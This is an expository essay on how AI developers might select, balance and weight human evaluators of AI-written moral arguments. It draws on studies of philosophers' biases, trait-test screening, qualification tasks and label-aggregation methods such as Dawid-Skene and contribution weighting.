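In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of moral scenarios affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. They gave scenarios, including the two trolley dilemmas, in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People who have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge tend to judge pulling the switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers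 endorsed afterwards, so they seem to have fitted their principles to judgments that depended partly on the order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more reflection would make philosophers less biased. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This reduced neither the order effects nor framing effects, which occur when people judge the same outcome differently depending on whether it is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion, were just as susceptible.

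Rini (2015) objects in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* that trolley dilemmas are familiar to philosophers but new to most other people. The two groups were therefore doing different tasks, so similar results don't show that they have similar abilities. This objection weakens the comparison between the groups, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to hire philosophers. The philosophers' answers still depended on the order in which the dilemmas were presented, and familiarity might have been expected to make their answers more stable.

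Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of them, but in some cases less than the laypeople did.

Philosophers can also reply that they are trained to assess arguments, whereas participants in these experiments gave verdicts on cases. Someone whose opinion about the footbridge is unstable might still see at once that the nurse's second recollection proves nothing about the patient. This reply is plausible, since psychological scientists were better than students at detecting fallacies, but the order-effect experiments don't test it. Researchers could test it by giving philosophers and other educated people arguments with the same planted flaws, in different orders, and comparing both the groups' d′ and how much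 their ratings change with the order. Until then, anyone who employs philosophers as raters should vary the reading order for them too.

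## Screening evaluators by test score

A developer who doesn't want to rely on philosophers could give applicants a reasoning test and hire those who score highest. How much this improves the panel depends on how closely test scores correlate with sensitivity to argument quality and how selective the developer is.

### What selection buys

Suppose a developer expresses applicants' test scores and their sensitivity in standard deviations from the average. If the two correlate at r, people one standard deviation above average on the test will be, on average, r standard deviations above average in sensitivity. The expected gain from hiring the top scorers is therefore:

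gain in sensitivity = r × i

Here i is the average standardized test score of the people selected. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 20 percent average 1.40. With a correlation of .30, the gain is .30 × 1.40, or 0.42 standard deviations.

The 1.40 follows from the shape of the curve, but the .30 is an assumption. The studies of AI-written moral arguments report no such correlation for any of the four traits. The nearest measured figures are correlations of .36 and .37 between the Argument Evaluation Test and the SAT, which measures cognitive ability.

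A gain of 0.42 standard deviations is useful, but about a third of the people selected would still be less sensitive than the average applicant. If applicants have an average d′ of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, selection raises the average to 1.31. A typical evaluator would then rank a strong argument above a weak one 82 percent of the time, up from 78 percent.

### What comes with it

The same formula applies to anything else that correlates with the test. In the sample of about 680 Americans, scores on the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) questionnaire correlated .356 with liberal views. Hiring the top 20 percent of scorers would move the panel's average .356 × 1.40, or 0.50 standard deviations, towards liberal views. If half the applicants were liberal and half conservative, about 70 percent of those hired would be liberal.

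Studies of the correlation between cognitive reflection and utilitarian judgment are small and inconsistent, but .20 is a reasonable guess. That implies a shift of 0.28 standard deviations in utilitarian judgment, which would turn an even split into about 61 to 39.

| Share hired | Applicants per hire | i | Gain in sensitivity (r = .30, assumed) | Shift towards liberal views, selecting on AOT (r = .356, measured) | Shift towards utilitarian judgment, selecting on reflection (r = .20, assumed) |
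|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.06 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

A stricter cutoff doesn't improve the trade-off, because the selection intensity, i, multiplies the gain in sensitivity and the side effects equally. If AOT correlates .30 with sensitivity, selecting on it at any cutoff will move the panel about 1.2 times as far towards liberal views as towards greater sensitivity.

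A rough calculation shows how this could affect ratings. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, each step of agreement on a seven-point scale raised an argument's rating by about a third of a point. Suppose agreement with a typical liberal claim has a standard deviation of two steps and correlates .50 with political views. A panel that is 0.50 standard deviations more liberal would then agree with the claim half a step more, so it would rate essays for the claim about 0.16 points higher and essays against it about 0.16 points lower. An essay for the claim would gain about 0.33 points relative to an equally good essay against it, which is two fifths of the gap between the ratings of good and inconsistent arguments in that experiment.

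### What changes the sum

The r in the formula is the correlation between sensitivity and applicants' observed scores, so chance errors in the test have already lowered it. A longer test would raise r. If the five reflection problems in the Finnish study correlated .30 with sensitivity, ten such problems should correlate about .34, and the gain would rise from 0.42 to 0.48. The shift towards utilitarian judgment would grow in the same proportion.

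Reliability alone doesn't make a test useful. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports alphas of .94 for the 18-item need for cognition questionnaire and .85 for the 13-item AOT questionnaire, but in the Finnish study AOT predicted fallacy ratings much better than need for cognition did.

The gain from screening also depends on what the evaluator already believes. Given the correlations of −.39 and −.11 in the Finnish study, the top 20 percent on its combined score for reasoning and thinking style would be 0.55 standard deviations stricter than average about bad arguments whose conclusions they agree with, but only 0.15 stricter about bad arguments whose conclusions they disagree with. Part of this may be strictness towards all arguments, which isn't worth screening for.

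If applicants already know the puzzles or get the answers from a chatbot, r falls and the developer pays for testing without getting the gain. Even if applicants take the test honestly, hiring the top 20 percent means recruiting and testing five people for each evaluator. At three minutes per test, that is trivial if the evaluator will work for months, but not if she will rate only two or three essays. Hiring the top 1 percent instead takes twenty times as many applicants and doesn't quite double the gain.

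### Reflective people as fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested what a panel gains from people with high CRT scores, using news articles rather than moral arguments. Facebook's algorithms had picked out most of the 207 articles as possibly misleading or widely shared. The researchers had 1,128 Americans on MTurk each rate the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines. They measured these ratings against the judgments of three professional fact-checkers who had researched every article.

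The researchers compared crowds of 26 people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Crowds of people who scored above the median on the CRT agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of people who scored at or below it, but not significantly more than crowds that included both high and low scorers.

One reason is that averaging 26 ratings cancels out many chance errors, whoever makes them. Another is that the mixed crowds already contained high scorers. By the selection formula, the top half of a pool is 0.80 × r above the average and the bottom half is the same distance below it. The top half therefore differs from the whole pool by only half as much as it differs from the bottom half, which makes the difference harder to detect.

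Screening did help smaller crowds. A crowd of only high scorers needed about half as many people to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. But a developer who keeps the top half has to test twice as many people, so screening doesn't reduce recruitment. It saves money if each evaluator goes on to rate many essays.

Selecting only Democrats also roughly halved the number of people needed. The Democrats may have been better judges of accuracy, or they may have shared the fact-checkers' leanings, and we can't tell which from their agreement with the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased. A developer who validates a screening test against experts' opinions could run into the same problem.

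### Qualification tasks for people who rate AI output

Several recent projects tested raters on samples of the work itself. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) needed people to evaluate AI-written summaries, so they had applicants rate summaries from 20 samples that an expert had already rated. Applicants passed if their scores correlated at least .65 with the expert's on each of four qualities, such as faithfulness to the source. Of 787 applicants, 167 (21 percent) passed.

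Raters who passed the qualification test agreed well, with coefficients between .70 and .84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, Liu and colleagues also sent reminders when agreement fell and excluded raters whose ratings diverged from the others'. They had no unscreened group for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the test contributed to the agreement.

*SAM Audio* (2025) describes a similar procedure for choosing people to rate an AI system's audio output. Applicants scored 40 samples that experts had labelled. A statistical model estimated how much each applicant's scores typically differed from the experts', allowing for unfinished tests, and the researchers kept the 128 applicants with the lowest expected error.

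In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), crowd workers compared pairs of answers to questions, and their average agreement was 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers dealt with less competent workers and with pairs of answers too similar to tell apart. Because the increase reflects both changes, the gain from screening alone is unknown and may be smaller. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the judgments became more accurate, since removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement even when the majority is wrong.

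Raters who have passed a test still disagree about contested matters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six of eight applicants qualified to label German-language TikTok material for hate speech through a process that included a 50-item test. Pairs of raters agreed on more than 90 percent of items about clear-cut topics but on only 56 to 69 percent of items about contested ones.

Changing what evaluators are asked to do may help more than choosing different evaluators. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks and the accompanying drafts. Asking reviewers to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to their mental load. Reviewers' thinking dispositions affected how likely they were to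 revise a judgment, but overreliance depended mainly on what the researchers asked them to do.

### Testing the skill itself

A direct test, in which applicants judge arguments of known quality, should select better than a trait test. The correlation between a test's scores and the ability it measures is the square root of the test's reliability. When Münchow and colleagues had students classify implausible arguments, the reliability was .54, which gives a correlation of .73. The top 20 percent of applicants on such a test would score an average of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so hiring them would raise sensitivity to that kind of argument by .73 × 1.40, or 1.03 standard deviations. That is more than twice the gain from a trait test with a correlation of .30.

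People who judge short test arguments well may not judge long essays well. If the two abilities correlate .60, the gain on essays falls to 0.62. The direct test still gives a larger gain than the trait test if the correlation is above .41. A correlation that high seems likely, since skill carried over between types of everyday argument, but nobody has measured it for essays written by AI systems.

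If a direct test has equal numbers of planted flaws on both sides of a dispute, an applicant who rates arguments by whether she agrees with them will do badly whichever side she is on. The developer can also compare the pass rates of applicants on each side and examine any items that one side finds much harder.

The main weakness of direct tests is the answer key. Liu and colleagues relied on one expert for each subject, so applicants who shared that expert's tastes were more likely to pass. This may matter little for summaries, where anyone can check a claim against the source, but it would matter a great deal for moral reasoning. Direct tests also take longer than the CRT. A developer could screen applicants with the CRT first, but this would bring some of the side effects of selecting for reflection.

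Even a good direct test won't produce a panel free of myside bias. Bias on one issue is a poor predictor of bias on another, so applicants who are fair about euthanasia could still be biased about medical honesty.

### Balancing the panel

Because screening can't remove myside bias, a developer may try to make opposing biases cancel out. One way is to divide applicants by moral or political view and hire the best scorers in each group. Suppose half of the applicants are liberal and half conservative. If the developer hires the top 20 percent of each half on AOT, the panel is evenly split and its average test score falls only from 1.40 to about 1.34. The gain in sensitivity falls only from 0.42 to 0.40, provided that political view doesn't help predict sensitivity once the test score is known.

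Balancing therefore reduces sensitivity very little, but it requires different pass marks. In this example, a conservative needs to score about 0.5 standard deviations above the average of all applicants, and a liberal about 1.1. Some liberals will lose their place to conservatives with lower scores. Applicants who learn about the rule also have a reason to misstate their views.

A panel balanced by politics can still be unbalanced in other ways. If a developer also divides applicants by religion and utilitarian judgment, there are eight groups, and a panel of 26 has only about three people from each. Broad labels may also miss the convictions that matter, as the general sexism questionnaire did in the study of arguments about sexual violence. A developer who wants ratings of essays about medical honesty should therefore balance the panel by what people think about medical honesty.

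Opposing biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and no amount of balancing corrects a mistake that both sides make.

### Rawls's competent judges

The American philosopher John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed choosing moral judges by their general qualities. He wanted to find moral principles by looking for rules that would reproduce the considered judgments of competent people, so he had to say who is competent. He named four requirements:

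- A competent judge has normal intelligence, as intelligence tests measure it.
- She knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and the facts of the case.
- She is reasonable, which means that she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind and tries to allow for her own prejudices.
- She understands the interests at stake, either from experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them.

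The third requirement closely resembles AOT, but the fourth has no counterpart among the four traits. An evaluator could solve every CRT problem without understanding what it is like to be a frightened patient, and so may not notice that an essay has left out the patient's fear.

Rawls also wrote that the required intelligence "should not be set too high", because he assumed that ordinary people have moral insight. He wanted a minimum standard, which is different from hiring the top 20 percent. If a developer rejects only the bottom 20 percent, i is 0.35. With the same correlations, sensitivity rises by about 0.1 standard deviations and the panel moves about 0.12 towards liberal views.

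His most useful rule for developers is that a judge's competence must not depend on their moral opinions. He planned to support principles by showing that competent judges follow them, which would be circular if he had defined competent judges as people who accept those principles. A developer makes this mistake by hiring only people who approve of pushing the man off the footbridge and then reporting that the panel prefers utilitarian essays. AOT questionnaires come close to making it by accident when their use of the word "belief" lowers religious people's scores.

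Rawls also required that judges have nothing to gain or fear from deciding either way. An evaluator who would lose her job if her ratings differed too much from other people's doesn't meet this condition, because she has a reason to hide a minority view. Allen and colleagues did not pay participants for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because that would have exposed the crowd to the same charge of bias.

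### Can a sound test select worse judges?

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated citizens extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, David Estlund (2003) accepts that education helps people govern wisely but denies that this justifies Mill's scheme, because educated people may also be more likely to have a trait that worsens their decisions. For example, if people who sought education were more racist than others, their racism could cancel out the benefit of their education.

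Mill's supporters could give the extra votes to a group of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the group could still differ in ways that nobody can measure or has thought of. He argues that this suspicion is reasonable, not that it is true, and that political power needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject.

Ingham and Wiens make the statistical point more general in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. Statins reduce a person's risk of heart disease, but people who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, political knowledge may improve a person's vote even if knowledgeable voters vote no better than others, perhaps because committed partisans are the most eager to learn about politics. Ingham and Wiens conclude that there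 is no reason to expect an electorate chosen by a knowledge test to vote better.

Reflection may help anyone spot a bad argument, but a panel of people with high CRT scores won't necessarily judge arguments better, because high scorers may also tend, for example, to be impatient with arguments from tradition or unfamiliar with illness.

The best reply is to measure whether evaluators notice planted flaws. Ingham and Wiens stress that checking which voters chose correctly requires controversial assumptions about which choice was right, but developers already know which flaws they planted. Any hidden fault that makes high CRT scorers miss such flaws lowers the measured correlation between the CRT and sensitivity, so the expected gain already accounts for it. A developer who merely assumes a correlation of .30 can't give this reply.

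Screening also works only for faults that the criterion can detect. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between bridge designs, because the other ways engineers differ from the public either don't affect the choice or are ones a selection panel can control for, such as conflicts of interest. Deciding whether the nurse's recollection proves that the patient asked to know is this kind of task. But how much weight an essay should give the patient's anxiety is more like a political question, and people who score high on finding planted flaws may not judge it well.

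Hiring an evaluator also differs from giving someone a vote, because nobody has to obey her. But if many people take moral advice from a system trained on her panel's ratings, they have some reason to ask how the developer chose the panel. An unscreened panel isn't necessarily fairer. Two thirds of the people Allen and colleagues recruited had a bachelor's degree, and 54 percent preferred the Democratic Party. Ingham and Wiens likewise say that their objection is not an argument for universal suffrage.

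In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Jason Brennan (2018) answers that some forms of rule by the knowledgeable escape the problem. One of his examples is a lottery that picks citizens at random, trains them and lets them vote. Ingham and Wiens agree that this works if everyone picked takes part and nobody has to pass a test afterwards, but Brennan's version includes a test, which brings back the selection bias. A developer could avoid the test by recruiting a random sample of people, training them and keeping them all. Selection would then add no hidden bias, but the panel would improve only as much as the training helped, and the brief lesson in the Swedish experiment helped only slightly.

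## Weighting the ratings of evaluators

A developer can count some evaluators' ratings more than others' instead of turning low scorers away. This keeps the panel's variety of views, but the developer has to work out how much each person's rating should count.

### The best weights for independent judgments

Suppose evaluators say only whether an argument is strong or weak, and half the arguments are strong. Each evaluator is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent of one another. According to Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that the most accurate way to combine such judgments is a vote in which each person has this weight:

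weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If someone who is right 90 percent of the time calls an argument strong, the odds that it is strong rise by a factor of .9/.1, or 9. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time, the factor is 1.5. Factors from independent judgments multiply, so their logarithms can be added, and these logarithms are the weights. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her rating of "strong" counts as evidence that the argument is weak.

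If three evaluators have accuracies of .9, .6 and .6, a majority vote is right when all three are right (.324), when the best one and exactly one other are right (.432) or when only the two weaker ones are right (.036), for a total of 79.2 percent. The weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker evaluators together can't outvote the best one. The weighted vote therefore always follows her and is right 90 percent of the time. It would take six evaluators with an accuracy of .6 to outvote her.

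When accuracies are closer together, weighting may not change the result. With accuracies of .75, .65 and .65, the two weaker evaluators have a combined weight of 1.24, against 1.10 for the strongest, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

### Why trait scores give weak weights

A developer who knows only an applicant's test score has to predict the applicant's accuracy from it. Suppose accuracy averages .70 with a standard deviation of .08 and correlates .30 with the test. People who score one standard deviation above average on the test then have an expected accuracy of .70 + .30 × .08, or .724, and people who score one below have .676. Their weights are 0.96 and 0.74, a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio is 2.6 for people whose actual accuracy is one standard deviation above and below average.

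The table also includes two direct tests, in which evaluators judge arguments with and without planted flaws. The tests' correlations with accuracy follow from the same assumptions and the number of items.

| Basis for the weights | Correlation with accuracy | Expected accuracy, one deviation above and below | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait test | .30 | .724 and .676 | 1.3 |
| 20 test arguments | .62 | .750 and .650 | 1.8 |
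| 100 test arguments | .87 | .770 and .630 | 2.3 |
| True accuracy | 1.00 | .780 and .620 | 2.6 |

If a high scorer's vote counts 1.3 times as much as a low scorer's, the weights rarely change the outcome. In a panel with an odd number of members, each one standard deviation above or below average on the trait test, the weighted vote can overturn a majority only if there are at least nine members. With nine, this happens only when four high scorers disagree with five low scorers.

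Weighting by a trait score in this way shifts the panel's average on that trait by about 0.13 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift from hiring the top 20 percent. The gain in sensitivity and any tilt towards liberal or utilitarian views are also about a tenth as large.

Direct tests also need care, because a perfect score produces an infinite weight. An evaluator who gets all 20 arguments right has an estimated accuracy of 1, so her vote would override everyone else's. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious alternative that uses estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This avoids infinite weights but can't take full advantage of one outstanding evaluator. The expected accuracies in the table avoid infinite weights by pulling each person's result towards the average.

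### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' medical records. For essays that are either strong or weak, the method has four steps:

1. Guess how likely each essay is to be strong, for example from the share of evaluators who called it strong.
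2. Treat these guesses as correct. Use them to estimate what share of essays are strong, and how often each evaluator says "strong" to strong essays and to weak ones.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the chance that each essay is strong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method settles on the rates below, with half of all essays strong, and the evaluators disagree about one essay.

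| Evaluator | Says "strong" to strong essays | Says "strong" to weak essays | Verdict on this essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | Weak |
| B | 70% | 50% | Strong |
| C | 60% | 40% | Strong |

If the essay is strong, the chance of these three verdicts is .1 × .7 × .6, or .042. If it is weak, the chance is .8 × .5 × .4, or .160. The probability that the essay is strong is therefore .042 / .202, or 21 percent, although most of the panel called it strong.

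The method uses the same two rates for each evaluator as signal detection does, so it allows for leniency. For an evaluator who accepts 98 percent of strong arguments and 58 percent of weak ones, a rating of "strong" multiplies the odds that an argument is strong by only 1.7, but the rarer rating of "weak" divides them by 21. A single weight for each evaluator would lose this difference.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre workers sorting products into categories. Weighting their votes by reliability was no better than a majority vote, but Dawid and Skene's method was 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than either. When workers' error rates depended on the true category, Dawid and Skene's method was 8.7 to 10.8 points more accurate than a majority vote.

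### When evaluators share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's method gets its information from who agrees with whom. If two evaluators make independent mistakes, are equally accurate on strong and weak essays, and half the essays are strong, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Three evaluators with accuracies of .9, .6 and .6, compared in pairs, would agree 58, 58 and 52 percent of the time. A developer who saw only these three rates could calculate the accuracies if she assumed that the evaluators did better than chance.

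Now suppose the two weaker evaluators share a conviction about medical honesty and often make the same mistakes. Each is still right 60 percent of the time, but they agree on 80 percent of essays. The same calculation estimates their accuracy at 89 percent each and the best evaluator's at only 60 percent. When those two outvote her, the method puts the chance that they are right at 98 percent, but the true chance is 16 percent.

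*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. In that example, a method that assumes the judges are independent picks the wrong label even when it is given each judge's true accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in ten AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of .21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is:

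n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × .21) = 3.5

If their errors were correlated to the same degree, a hundred judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these errors. Human evaluators' errors may be more or less correlated, but evaluators who share a moral conviction are unlikely to make independent mistakes about essays that touch on it.

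### Treating a moral minority as error

These methods treat as true whatever best explains the pattern of agreement among evaluators, and in ethics that may have little to do with argument quality. If evaluators mostly reward essays they agree with, the two categories that Dawid and Skene's method finds may be essays for and against disclosure rather than strong and weak ones.

Suppose 80 percent of evaluators think doctors should disclose harmless mistakes, and both sides are too generous to essays that argue for their own view. Where the two sides disagree about an essay, the method will treat the majority's verdict as correct and the minority's as a mistake, even though both sides have the same bias. If they disagree about a third of the essays, a consistent member of the minority will seem to be right 67 percent of the time, the same as someone who guessed on two thirds of the essays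 and judged the rest correctly.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 people, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, who labelled 500 items. On divisive items, the two groups held different true opinions. Each item got five labels, so the minority would outnumber the majority on only about 6 percent of items. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid and Skene's method and four others got worse at recovering the minority's opinions but stayed accurate for the majority.

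Ivey and colleagues' method estimates a separate answer for each group and treats a label as noise only if it differs from the answer of the labeller's own group. In a simulation, its estimates of people's competence correlated .81 with their true competence, compared with .58 for an older method that assumes one right answer. The simulation favoured their method because everyone belonged to a known group and each group had a single opinion about each item.

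*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with each other, which could reveal divisions that demographic labels miss. But *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that some polarization among raters can't be attributed to any possible grouping of them.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and argues that statistical models "misdiagnose pluralism as error". The criticism applies to Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, two well-known datasets of moral judgments used to test AI systems. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) points out that both take majority votes as the correct answers.

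However, some disagreement comes from error. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined disputed labels in a dataset of possibly sexist posts and judged 76 percent of the disagreements valid, meaning that someone could explain and justify the minority's label, and the rest noise. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks the nurse's second recollection proves that the patient asked to know is mistaken, whatever her moral views. If a developer treated her verdict as one more perspective, the panel could no longer detect bad reasoning.

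A developer can reduce both risks by estimating weights only from arguments with planted flaws, in equal numbers on each side of the dispute. For essays without an answer key, she can report each moral group's average rating separately, though she may still have to combine these averages to train a model. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), which models how different groups rate toxic language, calls the choice of whose view to prioritize normative. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests, for example, giving higher quality scores to raters from minority groups. That may be a good policy for detecting hate speech, but the higher scores wouldn't mean those raters were more accurate.

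### Weighting people by what they add

An accurate person adds little to a panel if she is right only when everyone else is. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore weighted forecasters by their contribution, which is how much each one improved the crowd's average.

For example, five people give probabilities of 90, 70, 70, 70 and 50 percent for an event that then happens. The average is 70 percent. On Budescu and Chen's scale, where 100 is perfect, a forecast for a yes-or-no event loses 100 times the square of its error, so the crowd scores 100 − 100 × .30², or 91. Without the person who said 90 percent, the average would be 65 percent and the score 87.75, so she contributed 3.25 points. Without the person who said 50 percent, the score would be 93.75, so he contributed −2.75. Budescu and Chen average each person's contributions over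 many past events, drop everyone whose average is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their averages.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts of current events from 1,233 volunteers. Among the 420 who had answered at least 10 questions, the plain average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average scored 88.3, which closed 28 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Weighting the same people by their own past scores gave 77.4, worse than the plain average. Budescu and Chen's explanation is that forecasters tend to do well or badly together, so their own scores hardly distinguish them. Contributions identify people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong.

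The volunteers' contributions correlated only weakly with their education, forecasting experience, self-rated knowledge and time spent reading the news. None of these is a reasoning trait, but the result is a reason for caution about weighting people by background measures.

Contribution weighting can protect a minority, because an evaluator who notices a flaw that most of the panel missed gets a high weight. But it works only when the right answer is eventually known, as it is with forecasts and planted flaws. If a developer used the panel's consensus instead, evaluators would get less weight for disagreeing with it, even when they were right.

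Skill at finding planted flaws also may not carry over to other faults. When Budescu and Chen applied their method to professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth, 41 percent of forecasters improved the group's average forecast for one but not the other.

### Small selected crowds

A simpler compromise is to rank evaluators, keep the best few and weight their ratings equally. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 economic forecasts. Averaging the estimates of the three to six people with the best records was consistently more accurate than relying on the top person, and at least as accurate as averaging everyone's.

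One reason not to rely on the top person is that past success is partly luck. Mannes and colleagues describe an economist who was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. To use a small crowd, the developer only has to identify some of the better people rather than the best one, and their individual errors can still cancel out.

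Budescu and Chen found much the same with inflation forecasts. Accuracy peaked when they averaged the top six contributors, and equal weights did slightly better than unequal ones for a group of that size. Forecasts from fewer than three contributors were less accurate than the unweighted average of everyone.

All these researchers selected people based on their past performance on the task itself. Mannes and colleagues warn that without valid signs of expertise, a developer may select some of the worse judges. A trait score with a correlation of .30 is a poor substitute for that performance record.

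Small crowds can outperform larger ones even when their members are chosen at random. The Santa Fe Institute describes research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of about five to seven tended to do better than larger ones on qualitative decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis. This can happen when some questions mislead most people. Suppose each evaluator has an 80 percent chance of judging each of 60 essays correctly, but only a 40 percent chance for each of 40 others, whose flaws are well hidden. On average, one evaluator judges 64 percent of the essays correctly, and a majority of seven judges about 70 percent correctly. A majority of 101 manages only about 61 percent, because it gets almost all of the first group right but almost all of the second wrong.

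There is also a case against counting only the ratings of reflective people. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. They told some to think carefully and others to answer from intuition within seven seconds. Averages of 48 careful answers were off by 88 years, and averages of 48 intuitive answers by 82. Averages that mixed the two equally were off by 52 years. The errors of two careful people were weakly correlated (.18), while those of a careful person and an intuitive one were almost uncorrelated (−.03).

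This advantage may not extend to judging arguments. Guesses about dates can be too early or too late, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. But people who skim an essay with a hidden flaw will mostly rate it too high. Keck and Tang also told participants how to think instead of selecting them by trait, so their experiment doesn't show that a panel needs people with low CRT scores.
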